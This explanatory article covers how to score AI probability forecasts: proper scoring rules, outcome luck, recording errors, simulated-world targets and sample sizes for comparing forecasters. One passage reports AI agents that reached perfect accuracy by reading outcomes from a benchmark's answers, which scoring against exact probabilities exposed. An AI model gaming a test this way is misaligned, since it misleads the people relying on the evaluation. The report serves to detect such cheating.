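# Scoring AI forecasts when outcomes are a noisy view of the truth

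## What a forecast score measures and how luck enters it

A probability forecast assigns probabilities to the possible results of an uncertain event. For a yes/no question, such as whether a central bank will raise interest rates in March, the forecast is a single number between 0 and 1. For a question about a quantity, such as next year's inflation rate, it is a distribution over the possible values. Meteorologists have made such forecasts for decades, and volunteers compete at making them in online tournaments. Researchers now also use them to test AI systems, since good forecasting requires finding relevant evidence and reasoning under uncertainty, as Lee, Merrill and Karger point out in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026).

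An evaluator judges a forecaster by comparing the forecasts, which are probabilities, with the outcomes, which are each yes or no. Most tests of AI systems have an answer key. In forecasting, the ideal answer is itself a probability distribution, and each question yields only one draw from it, as Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026). A forecast of 70% can therefore be exactly right even if the event doesn't happen, and an event that had only a 50% chance can make a forecast of 95% look very good by happening.

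The outcome of a yes/no question is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The recorded outcome is what the evaluator wrote down, which occasionally differs. A crude way to compare forecasters is to count how often each gave the actual outcome a probability above 0.5. This discards most of the information in the forecasts, because 0.55 and 0.95 both count as "yes". The probabilist David Aldous, in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019), calls such counting "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasting ability.

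### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The best known is the Brier score, which goes back to Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), written at the US Weather Bureau. For a forecast q and an outcome y,

Brier score = (q − y)²

A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Anyone who answers 0.5 every time gets 0.25. The evaluator averages the scores over all the questions.

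Published scores come in several versions. Brier's original formula adds the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly twice the figure above. Some authors flip the sign so that higher is better. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI forecasting, now uses a "Brier Index" as its headline number, on which 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* explains that the change didn't affect the rankings because the index is a monotonic transformation of the Brier score.

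Brier wanted to stop a particular kind of gaming. It was often easier for a weather forecaster to work out which forecast would do well under the scoring scheme than to work out the weather, and the forecaster might then report something other than what they believed. A proper scoring rule removes the temptation: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports their actual belief. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability b and reports q. The score they expect is

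b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q²
= b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The report q appears only in the second term, which is zero when q = b and positive otherwise, so honest reporting is the only optimal strategy.

Many reasonable-looking rules fail this test. One is the plain distance |q − y|, used in place of its square. A forecaster who believes 0.7 then expects a score of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and a better score, 0.30, from reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggerated certainty. Properness matters even when the forecaster is software that isn't trying to game the score, because a developer who chose between versions of an AI forecaster by plain distance would tend to pick an overconfident one. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends strictly proper rules even for choosing a model's parameters.

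The log score is another strictly proper rule:

log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

On a yes/no question, the logarithmic score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not, where q is the probability the forecaster gave the event. It differs from the Brier score most sharply near certainty. A forecaster who gave 0.1% to something that then happened scores 6.9, and one who gave it zero gets an infinitely bad score that later forecasts cannot offset. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, argues that this infinite penalty, which some people regard as a defect, is sometimes accurate, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result has nothing left to bet.

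The log score depends only on the probability given to the result that occurred. With three or more possible results, the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability, so the two scores can rank forecasters differently, which cannot happen on a single yes/no question. In MacKay's football example, one forecaster puts win, draw and loss at 50%, 30% and 20%, another puts them at 55%, 45% and 0%, and the team wins. The second forecaster has the better log score because they gave the win more probability. The first has the better Brier score because the second put all the remaining probability on the draw.

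For forecasts of a number, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Pick any threshold x. The forecast implies some probability F(x) that the number will turn out to be x or less, and once the true value y is known, that is a yes/no question with an answer. CRPS is the Brier score on that question, added up over every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

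where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The result is in the units of the quantity itself, and for a forecaster who names a single value it is simply the distance by which they missed. Lee and colleagues use it for questions drawn from a strategy game, such as how many cities a civilization will have at a later turn. Suppose a forecaster gives 10 cities and 20 cities a half chance each, and the answer is 10. For every threshold between 10 and 20 the forecast probability is 0.5 and the truth is 1, so the score is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 cities. A flat prediction of 20 would have scored 10.

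The same example illustrates Du's complaint about CRPS. If the answer had been 15, to which the forecaster gave no probability, the CRPS would still have been 2.5, while the log score would have been infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, count CRPS's sensitivity to distance among its attractions, since a forecaster who comes close gets some credit. That seems right for city counts or inflation rates, but it is less attractive where a value in the middle means something quite different from the values on either side.

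A proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities, but different proper rules can rank other forecasters differently. Suppose an event has a 6% chance, one forecaster says 1% and another says 12%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.0589 and 0.0600, so the 1% forecaster is narrowly ahead. Their expected log scores are 0.286 and 0.247, so the 12% forecaster is well ahead, because the log score penalizes understating a rare event much more heavily than the Brier score does. More data will not make the two rules agree. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that the evaluator must choose a rule that suits the application, and it is safest to choose before seeing any results.

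### What the expected Brier score contains

The algebra behind properness also shows what the Brier score measures. Replace the forecaster's belief with p, the probability the event really has (what that means for an event that happens only once is a separate problem). With probability p the score is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q². Weighting and multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q². Adding and subtracting p² then gives

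expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same for every forecaster. Aldous calls it "irreducible randomness". It is the expected score of someone who knows p exactly, which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. The term (q − p)² is the forecasting error. Because the difference is squared, modest errors add very little to the expected score. For example, being off by ten percentage points adds 0.01.

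A Brier score on its own is little evidence of skill, because easy questions lower it for everyone. Scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, as Gneiting and Raftery stress in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). Bosse and colleagues tested several AI models on 1,499 questions about late 2025, of which 29% resolved "yes". A forecast of 29% on every question would have scored about 0.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.149. The irreducible term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, so the gap of 0.015 consists of a difference in forecasting error plus luck. The score doesn't show how much of the 0.134 was error and how much was unavoidable.

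Luck can easily outweigh skill on a single question. Let an event have probability 0.7, and let one forecaster say 0.7 and another 0.9.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens (70%) | Brier score if it does not (30%) | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who says 0.7 gives the true probability, so their expected score is better by 0.2² = 0.04. But the overconfident forecaster scores better whenever the event happens, so an evaluator with only this question would pick the worse forecaster 70% of the time.

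MacKay separates the luck out by writing the actual score on one question as a sum of three parts. With lower scores better, the sum is

(q − y)² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)² + (1 − 2q)(y − p)

The last part is the only one that depends on what happened. It averages zero, and its variance is (2q − 1)²p(1 − p). For the forecast of 0.9, the standard deviation is about 0.37, roughly nine times the 0.04 penalty for the forecast's error. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so its standard deviation is zero. In the example, 0.25 is also the expected score of the 0.9 forecast. Forecasts further from 0.5 are more exposed to luck, good and bad, whether or not the extra confidence is justified.

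Nobody can see p on real questions, so evaluators also look for patterns across many forecasts. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and long-run frequencies, so that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. A forecaster can have either without the other. Someone who gives the long-run rainfall frequency every morning is calibrated but does not discriminate. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, rain was more common when the forecaster gave it a higher probability, but it fell only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. That forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but was badly overconfident. The average of a proper score depends on calibration, discrimination, and how uncertain the events were to begin with.

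### Outcome luck and measurement error

The noise in the 0.7 and 0.9 example is outcome luck. The event had a probability, but only one of its possible outcomes occurred, and that outcome was recorded accurately. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the same problem in training AI forecasters, where the developer knows what happened in one timeline but never learns the correct probability. Outcome luck matters less as independent questions accumulate, because good and bad luck cancel. On a hundred such questions, the overconfident forecaster would stay ahead only if more than eighty of the events happened, and probably only about seventy would.

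Measurement error is the difference between what happened and what was recorded. A news report may be mistaken, an official statistic may later change, or the person or program resolving the question may misread its terms. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents resolve their questions and then paid an expert forecaster to check a random sample of 100. Four resolutions were wrong. The agents had swapped yes and no in two cases and answered questions they should have cancelled in the other two. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

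Adding more questions does not fix this kind of noise. Suppose the evaluator swaps yes and no on one question in twenty, at random, and the questions cover many events that each have a 5% chance. The record will correctly show "yes" for 4.75% of them (95% of the true 5%) and mistakenly show it for another 4.75% (5% of the remaining 95%), or 9.5% in all. A forecaster who says 5% is exactly right, but the gap between that forecast and the recorded rate adds 0.045², about 0.002, to the expected penalty. A forecast of 9% adds almost nothing. Luck may hide this difference over a few questions, but with enough of them the worse forecaster is practically certain to score better.

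*Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) identifies the general problem here, which is that a proper score leads the evaluator to favour good forecasts of the record, and these may be worse forecasts of the truth. The problem also affects forecasts of quantities. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) analyses a true value recorded with random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The errors don't change the average but they spread out the recorded values, so the forecast with the best expected score is wider than the real uncertainty warrants.

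Random recording errors do not always change which forecaster scores best. If an event has a 50% chance of happening, randomly swapping yes and no leaves the expected frequency at 50%, so the best forecast is still 50%. The risk is greatest for rare or nearly certain events, where even a small error rate can be as large as the probability of the less likely outcome. Ferro warns that changes in the quality of the records can also mask real changes in performance. If an evaluator starts resolving questions more carefully between two rounds of a benchmark, scores may improve even though no one has become better at forecasting.

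## Choosing what to score a forecast against

An evaluator can score a forecast against several targets, which do not all measure the same thing. For a real event, the targets are the eventual outcome and sometimes a market price. In a simulation, the evaluator can also run the same situation many times or look up facts that the forecaster never saw.

| Target | What a good score indicates | Where it is available |
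|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Accuracy about what happened, mixed with outcome luck | Real and simulated worlds |
| The event's probability, from exact calculation or from its frequency over replays | Accuracy about how likely the event was | Simulated worlds |
| A hidden state or parameter | Accuracy about the causes behind the outcomes | Mostly simulated worlds |
| A stand-in, such as a market price | Agreement with the stand-in | Mostly real events |

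Lee and colleagues ask forecasting questions about the strategy game Freeciv and score each forecast against a single continuation of the game. As a future extension, they propose running the game many times from the same point and scoring against the share of runs in which the event occurs. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses worlds simple enough that the exact probability is known without reruns. In one, a language model reads a short memo about a paper under peer review and estimates the chance of acceptance, which for one memo is exactly 0.860.

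*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses Freeciv, but some of its questions concern settings inside the game engine, such as how aggressive each computer-controlled civilization is or how often disasters strike. A model that forecasts well may still answer such questions poorly. Of the eleven language models in the main comparison, GLM-5.3 was the best at predicting quantities such as military strength, but it did no better than chance at ranking civilizations by personality. Hidden facts can also leave little evidence. A statistical model with access to 33 measures of behaviour, some of them unavailable to the forecasters, put only 59% of pairs of civilizations in the right order, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues score these answers by accuracy. To score confidence too, an evaluator can ask for a probability for each possible setting and use a proper scoring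 rule to score those probabilities against the engine's value.

### Probability depends on information

In the formula for the expected Brier score, p stood for the event's true probability, but that probability depends on what information it takes into account. A tossed coin has a 50% chance of landing heads to someone watching from across the room. Dawid (2014) notes in *On Individual Risk* that the result might be perfectly predictable given enough detail about the molecules of the thumb, the coin and the air. The limit on how well anyone can forecast therefore depends on the information they may use, and *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) builds this dependence into its definitions.

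A simulated world has at least three levels of information. The first is the description the forecaster reads, which in Lee and colleagues' benchmark is about 300 lines of text and six maps. The second is the saved game, which contains more, such as the civilizations' attitudes to one another. The third adds the random numbers the program is about to draw, and knowing those too would make the outcome certain. Replays use the second level, because they start from the saved game and draw new random numbers.

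Let P be the event's probability given the saved state, and let p be its probability given only the description. Many saved states fit the same description, and p is the average of P over them, weighted by how likely each state is. To score a forecast q against P, write q − P as (q − p) + (p − P) and square it:

(q − P)² = (q − p)² + 2(q − p)(p − P) + (p − P)²

Now average over the states that fit the description. Both q and p stay fixed, and p − P averages zero, so the middle term disappears. The last term becomes the variance of P:

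E[(q − P)² | description] = (q − p)² + Var(P | description)

The forecaster controls only the first term, so honestly reporting p is still optimal. Even so, its expected score is Var(P | description) instead of zero, because the forecaster cannot tell from the description which state the world is in.

Suppose the description mentions an army gathering near a border. In a quarter of the games that fit it, the neighbour is hostile and there is a 90% chance of war. In the rest the neighbour is friendly and the chance is 10%. Then

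p = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30
Var(P | description) = 0.25 × 0.6² + 0.75 × 0.2² = 0.12

A forecaster who says 0.3 has made the best possible use of the description, but their score against P is still 0.36 when the neighbour is hostile and 0.04 when it is friendly, which averages 0.12. A forecaster who says 0.1, assuming a friendly neighbour, averages 0.16. An evaluator who treated the better forecaster's 0.12 as forecasting error would be mistaken, because all of it comes from information the description left out.

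The same caution applies to the ceilings that Li and colleagues estimate by rerunning saved games. On their quantity questions, a perfect forecast would score 1 and a simple trend scores 0. The estimated ceiling for a forecaster who knows the full state is about 0.68, and the best model reached 0.37. Some of that gap may reflect information the model never had, but much of it seems avoidable. Across all their tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 51% of the way to the ceiling with a game manual and software tools, while the best unassisted model got 29% of the way from the same observations.

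Dai and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring against p. In their worlds the full hidden state settles the outcome, so P would always be 0 or 1. They average over everything the memo leaves out, which makes a perfect score possible in principle. It is still hard to achieve because the memo does not explain how its details affect the outcome, so the models have to learn that from examples.

### Why the expected rankings agree

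In the border example, the expected Brier scores against three different targets are as follows.

| Forecast | Against the outcome | Against P | Against p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The forecast of 0.3 leads by 0.04 in every column. The outcome, P and p all have the same average given the description, so changing the target changes every forecast's expected score by the same amount. Scoring against P instead of p adds 0.12 because the neighbour's attitude is unknown. Scoring against the outcome instead of P adds another 0.09 because of chance events after the game is saved.

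The result extends to other proper scores if the evaluator defines the score against a probability P as

P × (score if the event happens) + (1 − P) × (score if it does not)

This is linear in P, so its average over the possible states equals its value at p. With the log score, Dai and colleagues then subtract the score the exact probability would have received. The remainder is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the part of the log score that a better forecast could have avoided.

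An evaluator can use outcomes to compare two forecasters without knowing the actual probabilities. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) shows that under the Brier and log scores, the difference between two forecasters' average scores on outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the difference when they are scored against the actual probabilities. Scoring on outcomes therefore gives the right comparison on average, but with more noise.

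The size of that noise follows from the algebra of the Brier score. For two forecasts q₁ and q₂ and any target T,

(q₁ − T)² − (q₂ − T)² = (q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂ − 2T)

The variance of the difference is therefore 4(q₁ − q₂)² times the variance of T. In the border example, the variance of T is 0.21 for the outcome, 0.12 for P and zero for p, so scoring against P instead of the outcome removes 43% of the variance. The reduction would be larger if the neighbour's attitude mattered less. If the saved state determined the outcome, every replay would end the same way and there would be no reduction.

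Holzmann and Klar (2021), in *Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation*, prove a general version for forecasts of an average. A target keeps the expected ranking if it has the right average given the information behind the forecasts, and it sharpens the comparison if it also varies less than the outcome. Their main application is volatility, the variance of an asset's returns, which nobody can observe directly. They simulated daily returns and compared 1,000 forecasts from the type of model that had generated the data with forecasts from three cruder models. The correct model led each cruder model by only about one standard error when they scored forecasts against each day's squared return. Its lead grew to between 3.5 and 4 standard errors when they used the sum of squared five-minute returns instead. The benefit was less consistent on real Bitcoin prices, where it was slight under squared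 error and considerable under another scoring rule.

A stand-in has to meet the same condition. If a market price in the border example averaged 0.2, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.1 would tie, and a forecast of 0.2 would beat both. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) shows that even a stand-in with the right average can reverse a comparison on a particular day if it is far from the true value.

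### When the expected ranking changes

The rankings agree only if no forecaster has information beyond the description. Suppose a forecaster learns the neighbour's attitude and says 0.9 or 0.1 accordingly. Their expected score is 0.09 against the outcome and zero against P, the best in both cases. Against p it is 0.12, worse than the 0.04 of a forecaster who always says 0.1. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) proves that when forecasters make ideal use of their information, having more of it never worsens their expected score against outcomes. A probability that ignores the extra information, such as p, is therefore a poor target for forecasters who are free to look for more evidence.

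Scoring forecasts against the exact probabilities can help catch forecasters who look up the outcomes. Dai and colleagues describe AI agents that could reach perfect accuracy by reading the outcomes from the test answers. When the researchers scored the agents' answers against the exact probabilities instead, the agents' average accuracy fell below the best achievable from the memos alone.

Recording errors change the ranking because they change the average of the target. That is why a forecast of 9% beat the correct 5% in the earlier example.

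Selecting questions by their outcomes has a similar effect. If an evaluator scores only the border disputes that ended in war, a forecaster who always predicts war gets a perfect score, while the honest forecast of 0.3 gets 0.49. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper, and dropping a question gives it a weight of zero. The selection can be accidental. A question about whether something will happen before 2030 can often resolve "yes" early, but it usually cannot resolve "no" until the deadline, so a benchmark that scores questions as they resolve will at first contain too many that resolved "yes". *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted and comparing each group's forecasts with its average outcome. Replays do not remove the problem.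 If the evaluator kept only the games in which war broke out in most replays, the best forecast would be 0.9.

Equal expected scores also do not imply equal chances of winning. When a single border question is scored against the outcome, a forecast of 0.1 beats one of 0.3 whenever there is peace, which is 70% of the time. When it is scored against P, the 0.1 forecast wins whenever the neighbour is friendly, which is 75% of the time. Scoring against P, the less noisy target, therefore makes the worse forecaster slightly more likely to win a prize for the best score on that question, although it makes average scores over many questions more reliable.

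### Absolute error

The ranking can also change if the score is improper, like the plain distance discussed earlier, which is also called absolute error. Against a yes/no outcome, its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

This is a straight line in q, so its lowest value is always at q = 0 or q = 1. A forecaster who believes an event has less than a 50% chance should say 0, and one who believes it has more should say 1.

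If the evaluator knows p, however, the distance |q − p| is a good score. It is zero only when the forecast is right, and it shows how many percentage points the forecaster missed by. An evaluator cannot estimate it by substituting outcomes for p because, as Lai and colleagues point out, it has no "linear equivalent", a straight-line function of p that gives the same differences between forecasts. The Brier and log scores each have one, so the substitution works for them.

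The probability also has to reflect the information the forecaster had. Otherwise, absolute error against P rewards forecasting the median of P's possible values instead of their average. In the border example the median is 0.1, because the neighbour is friendly three-quarters of the time. A forecast of 0.1 has an expected error of 0.20, while the correct forecast of 0.3 has an expected error of 0.30, so the worse forecast scores better on average. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for forecasts of a number, where absolute error depends only on the median of the forecast distribution.

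Having too few replays also causes problems. One replay is a single yes/no outcome, so the best report is again 0 or 1. With two replays of an event that has a 30% chance each time, a forecast of 0.5 scores slightly better on average than 0.3. Squared error avoids this problem because the frequency over replays averages out to the true probability, however few replays there are. Using fewer replays makes the score noisier but doesn't change the best forecast.

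### The objection to true probabilities

So far, "the probability given this information" has meant something an evaluator could in principle calculate. But some philosophers and statisticians deny that a one-time event, such as a particular election or war, has any probability beyond what someone believes about it.

Bruno de Finetti championed the subjective view, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief, shown by the odds at which they would bet. In this view, if one forecaster says 30% and another says 50%, they disagree, but neither is closer to a true probability. Dawid, who leans towards this view, argues against judging forecasts as estimates of the "objective" risks of individual events, partly because those risks are unknown and partly because "there are no such things".

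The main rival is Karl Popper's propensity view, in which a physical situation has a real tendency to produce a certain result, much as arsenic has a tendency to kill whoever eats it. Dawid objects that the theory offers little guidance on how to find the value of a propensity, except from frequencies in repeated trials.

Frequencies do not determine the probability of a single event, because the event belongs to many groups at once. Dawid gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. One could estimate his chance of failing from his failure rate in other subjects or from other students' failure rate in statistics. The two rates will usually differ, and neither uses everything one might know about Karl and the exam.

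The dispute largely disappears in simulated worlds. An evaluator with a simulator can actually replay the same situation many times, whereas Dawid describes averaging over imaginary repetitions of the Earth's whole weather as closer to science fiction than to science. A believer in propensities can treat the saved game as having a tendency to end in war. A subjectivist can reach the same probability through a theorem of de Finetti's. If the order of the replays makes no difference to someone's beliefs, they must expect the frequency of war to settle to some value in the long run, and they should adopt that value as their probability for each replay once they learn it. This holds even though the program is deterministic, because the forecaster does not know the random numbers.

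For real events, subjectivists can keep most of the method. As Du notes, a scoring rule can be strictly proper even if no true distribution exists, and the proof for the Brier score needed only the forecaster's own belief. Average scores on outcomes are also facts about a forecaster's record, whatever one thinks about probability. But subjectivists have to give up Lai and colleagues' interpretation of a difference in scores as an estimate of who was closer to the actual probabilities. Someone who believes in propensities can keep that interpretation, though both would calculate the same difference from the same outcomes.

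*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (Wheatcroft, 2019) discusses a hypothetical match in which one forecast gave the home team a 100% chance of winning, another gave it 90%, and the home team won. Two earlier researchers had called the 100% forecast better. Wheatcroft replies that nobody can say which was better without knowing the match's underlying probabilities. A strict subjectivist would answer that there is nothing more to know, and that the 100% forecast did better on that match. Neither view implies that the 100% forecast came from a better forecaster.

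Dawid also describes something close to an objective probability that does not rely on propensities. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain every day from a fixed kind of information. An evaluator checks whether the average forecast matches the frequency of rain on every set of days that could be chosen in advance using the same information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Any two forecasters who pass all such tests will eventually give almost identical probabilities. This holds only in the long run, so it does not fix the probability for any particular day, and no method can guarantee forecasts that will pass. But it gives "the probability given this information" a meaning that depends only on forecasts and outcomes. It also reproduces the relation between p and P. On days when a forecaster who knows only past rainfall correctly says 40%, one who also knows the temperature and wind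 speed will give a range of probabilities that average 40% in the long run.

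## Working out how many questions are needed

Scoring against outcomes favours the better forecaster on average, but luck can decide who scores better over a small number of questions. In the earlier example, two forecasters say 0.7 and 0.9 about events that each have a 70% chance. Over ten independent questions, the overconfident forecaster scores better only if at least nine of the events happen, which has a probability of about 15%. The two tie if exactly eight happen, which has a probability of about 23%. Over 100 questions, the overconfident forecaster's chance of scoring better falls to about 1%.

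One forecaster can score better than another by luck, so evaluators plan a test of whether the gap is larger than luck would explain. They usually set the significance level at 5%, which means the test would wrongly find a difference 5% of the time if the two forecasters were equally good. They also choose the test's power, usually 80%, which is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size.

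### The sample-size formula

Let D be one forecaster's Brier score minus the other's on the same question. If they say q₁ and q₂ and the outcome is Y, the earlier formula for the difference gives

D = (q₁ − q₂)(q₁ + q₂ − 2Y)

Since Y averages p, the event's probability, and has variance p(1 − p),

mean of D = (q₁ − p)² − (q₂ − p)²
Var(D) = 4(q₁ − q₂)²p(1 − p)

The evaluator averages D over n independent questions. The standard error of that average, the typical size of its random error, is the standard deviation of D divided by √n. The test finds a difference when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true mean must be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 gives about 7.85, so

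n = 7.85 × Var(D) / (mean of D)²

Now suppose one forecaster is perfect and the other is always off by δ. The mean of D is δ² and its variance is 4δ²p(1 − p), which gives

n = 7.85 × 4p(1 − p) / δ²

| True probability | Off by 0.05 | Off by 0.10 | Off by 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,140 | 785 | 196 |
| 0.7 | 2,640 | 659 | 165 |
| 0.9 | 1,130 | 283 | 71 |

Halving the error requires four times as many questions. Comparing the forecasters who say 0.7 and 0.9 takes 165 questions, although the better one is very likely to be ahead long before that.

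So many questions are needed partly because the Brier score favors whichever forecaster is closer to the observed frequency. Suppose the true probability is 50%, and one forecaster says 50% while the other says 60%. The evaluator has to show that the frequency is below 55%, the midpoint between the two forecasts. With 785 questions, the standard error of the frequency is about 1.8 percentage points, and the five-point gap between 50% and 55% is 2.8 times that.

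It takes only about 190 questions to show that the frequency is not 60%, but this doesn't show that the forecaster who said 60% is the worse of the two. If the frequency settled at 57%, both forecasters would be wrong, and the one who said 60% would be closer.

On real questions nobody knows p, and usually neither forecaster is perfect. The evaluator can still see how far apart the forecasts are. Since 4p(1 − p) is never more than 1, the variance of D is never more than (q₁ − q₂)². An evaluator can therefore collect the forecasts, average their squared differences and calculate a safe number of questions before any outcome is known:

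n = 7.85 × average of (q₁ − q₂)² / (smallest Brier gap worth detecting)²

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) makes a similar calculation for AI agents competing against prices on Polymarket, a prediction market. It assumes that the agent and the market differ by 15 percentage points on events with a 50% chance. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 in Brier score then takes 348 questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes 1,392. These figures are for a one-sided test, which looks only for evidence that the agent is better. The two-sided test used here needs 27% more questions, or about 440 and 1,770. The calculation also implies that 14 questions are enough to detect an advantage of 0.10, but an advantage that large should be rare. When the forecasts differ by 15 points, it requires the market to be about 41 points from the true probability and the agent about 26.

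These formulas treat the gap in skill as the same on every question. If the gap varies and the evaluator wants to generalize to other questions of the same kind, the variation adds to the variance of D, though often only slightly. For example, a forecaster who is off by 0.20 on a quarter of questions and perfect on the rest has the same average penalty as one who is always off by 0.10. For events with a 50% chance, detecting that penalty takes about 810 questions for the first forecaster and 785 for the second.

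### Two simulations

In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, Nikos Bosse simulated contests between a perfect forecaster and imperfect ones. Each of the 1,000 replications had 1,000 events, with true probabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Bosse created the imperfect forecasts by adding noise to the true log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The same change in log odds moves a 50% forecast by more percentage points than a 95% forecast, which is appropriate because going from 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger claim than going from 50% to 55%. Bosse then compared the forecasters' log scores with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference on the same questions is too large to attribute to luck.

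In a tournament of 50 questions, a noisy forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect forecaster 24% of the time, and one with twice as much noise did so 8% of the time. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant in fewer than half of the replications. Under the approximation behind the sample-size formula, it would take about 800 questions to distinguish the forecaster who was off by 6.5 points from the perfect one with 80% power.

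A commenter on Bosse's article reached similar figures without a simulation. If each event has a 45% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 55% beats one who always says 45% whenever more than half the events happen. The chance of that is 24% with 51 questions and 8% with 201.

Aldous simulated 100-question tournaments in which the true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant had a fixed error size and was equally likely to forecast too high or too low by that amount on each question. Forecasts were cut off at 0 and 1. The table shows how often the more accurate of two contestants had the better Brier score.

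| Error of the better contestant | Rival's error 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 87% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | | 77% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.10 | | | 78% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.15 | | | | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.20 | | | | | 76% | 91% |
| 0.25 | | | | | | 73% |

A forecaster with an advantage of five percentage points wins about three contests in four, wherever the advantage falls on the scale. These chances apply to two contestants and are a poor guide to who wins a field of hundreds. They also look more encouraging than the sample sizes above because winning is easier than winning by a significant margin. A perfect forecaster beats one who is off by 0.05 in 73% of these tournaments, but would need about 2,100 such questions for an 80% chance of a significant result.

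The two simulations agree well. Bosse's errors average 6.5 points but vary in size, so their root mean square, the measure Aldous uses, is higher, at about nine points. At 100 questions, the approximation gives the perfect forecaster an 84% chance of winning, close to the 87% that Aldous found for an error of ten points. Both simulations assume independent questions and no measurement error, so real contests need more questions.

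### Why both forecasters should answer the same questions

When two forecasters answer the same questions, they share much of their luck. Suppose again that one says 0.7 and the other 0.9 about events with a 70% chance. The variances of their individual scores are 0.034 and 0.134. If they answered separate sets of questions, the variance of the difference between their scores would be the sum, 0.168. On the same questions it is only 0.034, because an event that fails to happen worsens both scores. With separate sets, each forecaster would need to answer about 820 questions instead of 165. Separate sets can also differ in difficulty, which adds more noise.

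Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. If the two average scores have standard errors A and B, and the scores have correlation r across questions, then

standard error of the difference = √(A² + B² − 2rAB)

Miller calls the reduction "free" because it requires no extra questions, but it depends on the correlation being positive. On a single question, luck in the outcome helps or hurts both forecasters together only when their forecasts are on the same side of 50%. If one says 45% and the other 55%, either outcome helps one and hurts the other. Strong forecasters usually agree on which events are likely, so the correlation is positive in most question sets.

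Scores reported separately for each model don't show how correlated the models' scores are across questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve language models on 334 questions from 2024. The best two, OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, scored 0.1352 and 0.1386, each with a standard error of about 0.01. If the scores were independent, the gap of 0.0034 would have a standard error of 0.014. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would fall to 0.004, and the gap could still be due to chance.

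Smaller standard errors make modest improvements detectable. Bosse and colleagues compared a forecasting system with and without a step that broke each question into smaller ones. The Brier score was 0.132 with the step and 0.141 without it, a statistically significant difference. Two versions of one system probably make similar forecasts, which reduces the variance of D. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a comparison on 3,000 Polymarket questions, also uses paired differences. It calculates the Brier difference between two models on the questions both answered, and estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results and recalculating the difference.

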